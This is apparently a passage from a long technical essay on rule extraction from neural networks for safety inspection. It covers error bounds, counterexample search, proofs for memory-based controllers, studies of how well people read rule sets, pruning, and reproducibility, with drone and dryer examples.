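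The error from this model is at most 0.08 percentage points per pair, according to the paper. Seven drones form 21 pairs, so the worst-case total is 21 × 0.08 = 1.68 points, which alone exceeds the 1 per cent limit on collision probability. Adding the calculated probability for seven drones, 0.41 per cent, gives 2.09 per cent, so the paper is wrong to state that the error leaves the collision probability well below the limit. Even with five drones, which form ten pairs, the worst case is 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 per cent.

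The mistake may be in the 0.08 rather than the conclusion. This number seems to come from a test in which the researchers halved the data for the model and the total collision probability changed by 0.08 points. If so, they should not have multiplied it by the number of pairs. But a change seen in one test is not an upper limit on the error, so the study still has no valid worst-case figure.

Farooq and Iqbal outline a sounder method that would replace each estimated probability with a range. They expect this to raise the calculated collision probability for the drones to about 0.8 per cent, which is still below the limit. As described, the method would account for uncertainty about neighbouring drones but not for disagreements between the trees and the networks.

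The study attributes its limit, a probability of less than 1 per cent for loss of separation in drone operations, to a circular from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. The document it cites, the FAA's *Pilots’ Role in Collision Avoidance* (1983), advises pilots on how to watch for other aircraft, for example by scanning the sky in steps of at most 10 degrees and looking at each area for at least a second. It sets no probability limit and does not mention drones.

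The current edition, the FAA's *Pilots’ Role in Collision Avoidance* (2022), has no such limit either. It mentions drones only as something pilots should look out for and states that it is not mandatory. If the limit existed, the drones would break it, because the networks failed to keep them far enough apart in 2.2 per cent of missions.

The limit of 1 per cent is therefore the researchers' own choice. It is also lenient for aircraft, since even the simulated rate of 0.2 per cent means one collision in every 500 missions. Before relying on a check like this, an inspector should look up the regulation it cites.

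### Rules with proved error bounds

A result about the rules can still hold for the network when the two differ, if each rule has a proved limit on the difference. Suppose a rule predicts a power of r(m, T) in some region, and the network's power there is always within e points of that. If r(m, T) is at most 20 − e throughout the region, the network's power there is at most 20.

In the dryer, the average power over all readings at 60 °C or above is about 3 per cent, so a tree might contain the rule "if T ≥ 60, the power is 3 per cent". This rule easily passes the check. But the network's power there ranges from 0 to 40 per cent, so the rule can be wrong by 37 percentage points. Stating this error with the rule would show the problem.

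Splitting the region shows where the problem is:

- If T ≥ 60 and m ≤ 8, the power is between 0 and 20 per cent.
- If T ≥ 65 and m > 8, the power is between 0 and 20 per cent.
- If 60 ≤ T < 65 and m > 8, the power is between 0 and 40 per cent.

All three bounds are true. The first two rules prove that the requirement holds in 90 per cent of the area it covers, and the inspector can use the third to decide where to look for breaches.

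In *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference*, Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019) produce more precise rules of this type. Each rule gives the network's output, for inputs in a small region, as a polynomial in the inputs plus an error within a stated interval. According to the paper, finding the largest error directly is too difficult for current optimisation programs, even for tiny networks, so the method works in stages.

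1. Query the network at sample points in the region and fit a polynomial to its answers.
2. Approximate the polynomial with linear pieces, splitting the region until the difference is provably within a set tolerance.
3. Use an optimisation program to find the largest and smallest differences between the network and the linear pieces.
4. Add the errors from steps 2 and 3 to get an interval that is certain to contain the difference between the network and the polynomial.

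The dryer network's formula changes at 50 °C, but a single rule can cover the whole region where moisture (m) is 8 to 10 per cent and temperature (T) is 45 to 55 °C. The rule is that the power is 10m − 2T + 75 per cent, give or take 5 points. At 8 per cent moisture and 50 °C, for example, the rule gives 55 per cent and the network sets 60.

The error interval makes the check conservative. The rule predicts at most 85 per cent power in this region, so with the error added the inspector has to allow for 90. The network never goes above 80. If the limit were 85 per cent, the network would comply but the check would fail, and someone would have to split the region and calculate new bounds.

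Wurm's theorem does not apply to these rules because their outputs depend on the inputs. This dependence also helps in a feedback loop. In one example, Dutta and colleagues followed a mechanical system with a rotating mass, controlled by a network with 300 units. When they kept only the range of the network's outputs, the overestimates became too large after two control steps. With the polynomial rules, the calculation was still accurate after 20 steps. They tested the method on 11 networks with 50 to 500 units. The rules are for a program to use, though, since each covers only a small region and the method needs new ones as the system moves.

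If the controller chooses from a set of actions, the bound can be a list of the actions it might take. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) divides the input space of an aircraft collision-avoidance network into small cells. A verification tool finds all the advice the network might give in each cell. A model checker uses these lists to bound the probability of an accident, and the method splits cells further where safety depends on it. Unlike the drone trees, these lists include everything the network would do, so the result also holds for the network if the model of the aircraft is right.

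Some engineers avoid the need for a close match between the rules and the network by using the extracted rules as a shield. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) derives a simple program from a neural controller and proves that the program keeps the process safe. For a pendulum, the program can be a single linear formula. The program can differ greatly from the network as long as it is safe and can take over from the network in time.

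### Searching for counterexamples

Another way to improve the rules is to search for inputs where they are wrong, then extract the rules again. A solver can do this search in four steps.

1. Extract a rule set.
2. For each rule, ask the solver for an input on which the network breaks it.
3. If the solver finds one, add the input and the network's answer to the data, and extract new rules.
4. Repeat until the solver proves that no rule has a counterexample.

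With the dryer rules that have 99 per cent fidelity, the solver might return 10 per cent moisture and 60 °C as a counterexample to the first rule. For that input the network outputs 40 per cent power, which also breaks the requirement, so the inspector already knows that the network needs repair, whatever the next set of rules looks like.

If the search continues, the form of the rules determines whether it can finish. An oblique rule describes the triangle exactly: "if T ≥ 60 and 10m − 4T + 160 > 0, the power is above 20 per cent". With interval rules, a staircase of n boxes of equal width leaves out a total area of 5/n, where the rules are wrong. This area is 0.05 units for 100 boxes and never reaches zero, so the solver will always find another counterexample. The search can still end if rules for the area near the slanted edge can have the conclusion "the power may be above or below 20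 per cent".

*Prophecy* responds to a failed proof by narrowing the rule. It takes the rule that covers the most training examples, draws boxes around the inputs and unit values in those examples, and uses Marabou to try to prove the rule inside the boxes. If this fails, it fixes the unit values to those of a single example. If that also fails, it fixes the input as well. The last attempt always succeeds, because it covers only one input, whose answer is already known.

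In a test on handwritten digits, Marabou proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds. The rule covered 4,332 training images, and the proof holds for every input inside the boxes around them. In a 20-minute attempt on a rule for the digit 2, Marabou proved only that the network would not choose six of the other nine digits, and ran out of time on the remaining three. An inspector who receives a proved rule should ask how much it covers, because a proof about one image adds nothing to running the network on it.

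The same idea works for recurrent networks, which have a memory and process a sequence one input at a time. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) describe such a network with a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a limited number of states as it reads each symbol. They build the automaton with L*, a learning algorithm that needs two kinds of information. The first is how the network classifies particular sequences, which is easy to find by running it. The second is whether a proposed automaton is correct for all sequences and, if not, a sequence on which it fails.

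This second kind of question is harder to answer. Weiss and colleagues do so by comparing the automaton with a simplified, finite version of the network. The automata they extract are accurate, but the comparison can miss differences that don't appear in the simplified version, so finding no difference does not prove that the automaton matches the network.

### Proofs for controllers with memory

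Testing gives especially weak evidence about a controller with a memory, because a fault may appear only after a very long run. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small networks to do arithmetic by moving around a grid, reading and writing one digit at a time. After training on numbers of at most three digits, some correctly added 5,000-digit numbers. The longest of these calculations takes about 50 million steps.

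Even this does not prove that a network will always add correctly. Papazov and colleagues built faulty controllers that behave perfectly on all numbers of the lengths used in training but stop too early on longer ones. They also proved that no algorithm can calculate, for every pair of such controllers, a length up to which testing would be enough.

They therefore extracted finite controllers from the trained networks and proved that these work for inputs of any length. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs, and the researchers checked them. A further theorem states when the result also holds for the network. For one type of network, the correct action's score must always exceed every other action's score by more than ε + 2ρ. Here ε bounds how far the network's internal state drifts from the matching state of the extracted controller, and ρ bounds the effect of rounding on each score.

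For example, if the smallest lead is 0.3, ε is 0.05 and ρ is 0.001, the network always chooses the same action as the extracted controller. But the bound ε has to hold for runs of every length, which Papazov and colleagues support with measurements but do not prove. Their proofs are therefore complete for the extracted controllers, but they apply to the networks only if this assumption is true.

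## Whether a faithful rule set can still be read

Even a rule set that provably matches its network is of little use to an inspector who cannot read it. Critics of rule extraction suspect that short rule sets leave out part of the network's behaviour and that complete ones are as hard to read as the weights.

### What extra fidelity costs

In the drone study, more than doubling the size of the trees raised their fidelity by only 0.4 percentage points. Slanted boundaries help explain why gaining the last few points can require much larger rule sets. With four sensors, cutting the disagreement with the network to a tenth can take a thousand times as many interval rules.

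*Bern2Edge* shows a similar trade-off between length and coverage in predicting people's incomes from census records. Its compact rule sets covered between 77.6 and 89.5 per cent of the test cases, depending on the network, leaving at least one case in ten without a prediction. Larger sets covered 89.9 to 95.8 per cent but were slightly less accurate on the cases they covered, perhaps because the extra rules dealt with harder cases.

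These figures come from changing the settings of one method. A better method can produce rules that are shorter and more faithful. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) compares the methods AXSGC and LogicXGNN on networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as research papers linked by citations. Both methods had the same limit on tree depth.

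| Data | AXSGC fidelity | AXSGC rules | LogicXGNN fidelity | LogicXGNN rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAShapes | 100% | 6 | 100% | 4 |
| Cora | 90.7% | 77 | 78.6% | 318 |
| PubMed | 99.9% | 31 | 69.7% | 153 |

AXSGC builds rules from conditions that are sufficient to determine the network's decision in individual cases. Conditions that suit the network can therefore greatly reduce the number of rules, just as one oblique rule can replace many interval rules. However, these conditions may be harder to understand.

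Some tasks need few rules. *CORTEX* (2025) compares six extraction methods, and its own method described a network for credit data with an average of 12 rules, each with about four conditions.

Short rule sets can also differ from the network in a misleading way. The 2026 *NeuroRule* tested its rules on three clinical tasks, and most rule sets levelled off slightly below the network's accuracy. On cases unlike the training data, however, the rules were more accurate than the network. That helps anyone who wants to use the rules, but an inspector who read them would overestimate how well the network handles unusual patients.

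### Experiments with readers

The number of rules or forks in a model doesn't show how well people understand it. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (2011), Huysmans and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the lending trial, compared these three formats. Business students who had never used any of them classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and decided whether two models were equivalent. The researchers measured their accuracy, time and confidence.

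The results favoured decision tables, which the students also preferred. A table lets readers skip irrelevant inputs. Mues and colleagues describe a Bene1 applicant whom a reader of the table can accept after checking four of the seven inputs, whereas a reader of the rule list must first check that none of the five rules applies.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied the length of rule sets, using 2, 5 or 10 lines. The rules described the food preferences and illnesses of imaginary aliens, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Participants predicted a recommendation, checked a suggested one, or judged whether changing one input would change whether the suggestion was right.

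Each extra line added about a second to the answer time, so participants took eight or nine seconds longer with ten lines than with two. According to the paper's table, this effect was statistically significant only in the illness version, although the text names the food version. Participants rated longer rule sets as harder to use, but length had no significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues suggest that participants, who were told to put accuracy first, took more time instead of making more mistakes.

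The type of question mattered more than the length. Questions about a changed input took 14 to 21 seconds longer than simple predictions, and participants got more of them wrong. An inspector who compares loan applicants with incomes of €700 and €800 is answering this type of question.

In a related experiment, each newly defined term added about six seconds to the time participants took. They were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a combination of conditions instead of giving it a name. Shortening a rule set by naming common combinations may therefore make it harder to use.

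These results apply to people who could already read such rules. Only 367 of the 900 recruits remained in the analysis, mainly because the others failed the practice questions. The rule sets were also tiny. At one second per line, answering one question about ECLAIRE's 1,485 rules for particle physics would take about 25 minutes, but we can't tell from the experiment whether the trend continues that far.

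In *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017), 70 undergraduates had to understand a whole model and use it to predict two cases. They took less than half as long with the most compact model as with two older kinds of model. They were least accurate with an ordered list joined by "else if", possibly because each rule in such a list applies only when none of the earlier ones does.

People do not always find short rules more convincing, though. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), paid online participants saw pairs of rules, one short and one long, and chose the more plausible. Across 1,002 judgments, they tended to prefer the longer rules on two of the four datasets. The researchers deliberately chose topics on which participants could not reliably tell whether a rule was true. An inspector could similarly find a detailed rule convincing even if the network doesn't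 follow it.

### From students to inspectors

In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016), Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues asked 69 participants, including students and people with PhDs in data mining, questions about animal classification trees with 3 to 11 leaves. One task was to find an unusual property within a class, such as some birds being unable to fly, using a tree that puts those animals in a separate leaf. This is similar to what an inspector does when looking for a strange rule.

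The experts answered 89 per cent of these questions correctly and the students 64 per cent. When asked which properties would have to change for an animal to move to another class, the experts scored 96 per cent and the students 83 per cent. The two groups did equally well at checking whether a tree agreed with a given statement.

Students' results may therefore be a fair guide to how well inspectors can compare a short tree with a written requirement, but a poor guide to how well inspectors would notice a fault that nobody has described. Piltaver and colleagues also warn that surveying only students could give biased results.

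A medicines inspector may know much more than these experts about dryers and much less about decision trees, and has hours rather than seconds to answer. But real rule sets are often far longer, and nobody tells the inspector that there is something unusual to find. Even in trees with at most 11 leaves, the experts missed about one unusual property in nine.

Studies with paid volunteers raise similar doubts. The 338 participants in *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets* (2021), which compares layouts for rules, each received $4 for about 25 minutes. A better test would give working inspectors a rule set with a known fault and count how many find it.

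### Pruning extracted trees

If a faithful tree is too large, a program can extract it first and shorten it afterwards. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic try three kinds of cut:

- Limit the tree's depth and replace everything below the limit with the most common action there.
- Turn a fork into a leaf if nearly all the examples that reach it have the same action.
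- Run the controller, count how often it uses each node, and remove the least-used ones.

After each cut, the program also merges any two neighbouring leaves that give the same action, which doesn't change the tree's behaviour.

The program accepts a cut only if the shorter tree passes what the paper calls a non-inferiority test. For the third kind of cut, the average reward after step i must be at least

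min(max(Rᵢ₋₁ − Δ, Φ), R₀ − Δ)

where R₀ is the original tree's reward, Rᵢ₋₁ is the reward after the previous step, Δ is the largest loss allowed in one step, and Φ is an absolute floor. Suppose R₀ is 200, Δ is 10 and Φ is 160. The first cut must leave a reward of at least 190. If the reward is exactly 190, the next cut may lower it to 180, and so on down to 160. If a cut happens to raise the reward to 230, the next minimum is still only 190. When a batch of cuts fails, the program splits the batch in half and tries each half separately.

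On the spacecraft landing task, this process cut the tree from 1,024 leaves to 32 and kept 87 per cent of its reward. The original tree earned 90 per cent of the network's reward, and the smaller tree earned 78 per cent. Removing one more leaf lowered the average reward from 206 to 168. On most tasks, the reward fell sharply once the tree shrank below a certain size, but a cart-pole tree went from eight leaves to six without losing any reward.

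This non-inferiority test is less strict than those used in medical statistics because it compares only averages, without allowing for chance variation. Rewards for the 32-leaf tree had a standard deviation of 91, so an average over 25 runs, for example, would have a standard error of about 18. The floor also seems to have been low, because the published steps include a tree whose reward was 42 per cent below the original's.

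Removing the least-used nodes is risky for a safety-critical controller, since these may handle emergencies. For example, if a dryer never overheats during the test runs, removing the node that switches off its heater does not reduce the reward, so the pruning program can remove it.

The test also measures reward, not fidelity, so pruning makes more sense for a tree that will replace the network than for one meant to describe it. Ringer and Tokic did not test whether people understood the shorter trees better. They acknowledge that a larger tree with clear conditions may be easier to read than a smaller one.

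### Two extractions from one network

Many extraction methods query the network on randomly drawn inputs, so two runs on the same network can produce different rule sets with almost the same fidelity.

Suppose a tree can use only one test on the dryer's readings. A moisture test would give the wrong answer for 12 per cent of all readings, and a temperature test for 12.5 per cent. On 20 per cent of readings, exactly one of the two tests is wrong. In a random sample of 1,000 readings, the temperature test will look better more than a third of the time, so two runs on separate samples will end up with different tests almost half the time. In a larger tree, the first test affects all the later ones, so the two trees may look completely different.

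Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, warn that many published explanations may depend more on the sample than on the model. The later journal version, *Approximation trees*, found that common methods fail to reproduce a single stable explanation of the same model. Their remedy is to keep querying the model at each split in the tree until a statistical test shows that another sample would very probably produce the same split.

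Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, extend this idea from single forks to whole trees and rule lists. To choose reliably between two candidates, the required number of queries is about

n = 2z²σ²/d²

where d is the difference between their average errors, σ² is the variance of that difference for a single input, and z is 1.645 for a 5 per cent risk of a different choice next time. In the dryer example, d is 0.005 and σ² is about 0.2, so the method needs about 43,000 queries. If the difference were ten times smaller, it would need 4.3 million. The method stops at a preset maximum, so it may leave such near-ties unresolved.

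The method also limits the size of the candidate trees. Larger trees can have many more possible structures, which makes it harder to get the same one twice. Smaller trees are also easier to read.

Instability matters less if the tree replaces the network. As Zhou and colleagues point out, the tree then correctly explains how the system makes its decisions, even if chance partly determined its structure.

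### What an auditor should do with unstable rules

An auditor should not conclude much from the order of the questions in a single extracted tree, or from the inputs it leaves out. A better check is to repeat the extraction, perhaps 20 times, and see what recurs. A moisture threshold near 8 per cent that appears in nearly every run probably reflects the network's behaviour, while one that appears in only two may be an accident of sampling.

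Differences between runs also show where to query the network. Suppose two rule sets predict only whether the heater is on or off, and disagree on 8 per cent of inputs. On each of those inputs, one of them must mispredict the network's output, so their average fidelity can't be above 96 per cent.

Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues automate part of this in *AI/ML for Network Security* with a program called Trustee. It extracts several trees and keeps the one that agrees most often with the others on the same inputs. This makes the auditor less likely to receive an atypical tree. But all the trees could miss the same small region, such as the triangle of readings where the dryer network breaks its limit.

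If the auditor and the manufacturer agree on the extraction procedure in advance, including the source of the inputs, the number of queries, the size limit and the random seeds, someone else can repeat it and get the same rules. The manufacturer also can't run the extraction 100 times and submit the most favourable result.

Even with a reproducible rule set, the assessor needs access to the network, because research has found that a summary can look more compliant than the model it describes. Permission to query the network is enough to measure fidelity on inputs the assessor chooses and to repeat the extraction. To prove that a rule holds for every input, the assessor normally also needs the weights, or a way to run a solver on them at the manufacturer's site. The assessor should also confirm that the network is the same version that runs in the factory.

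### When only a machine can check the rules

Defenders of long rule sets reply that a computer can check a set that is too long for a person to read. Some of these checks, such as the search for contradictions, do not involve the network, so a rule set can pass them and still misdescribe the network it came from.

The reply is correct, but it removes much of the original reason for extracting rules, since a program can often check the network directly. An unreadable rule set is therefore useful mainly if it is exactly equivalent to the network and easier to verify.

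Readability still helps with questions that nobody has turned into a formal requirement, such as why a lender's network rejects applicants with higher incomes. People can investigate these without reading the whole rule set. In a balanced tree with 1,024 leaves, each decision takes only ten tests. Piltaver and colleagues found that difficulty depended more on the depth of the leaf a reader had to reach than on the number of leaves.

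A program can also select the rules that matter for a particular clause, for example those that apply above 60 °C. The inspector might then read 20 rules instead of 1,500, but could still miss a strange rule at 40 °C that they had no reason to look for under any clause.
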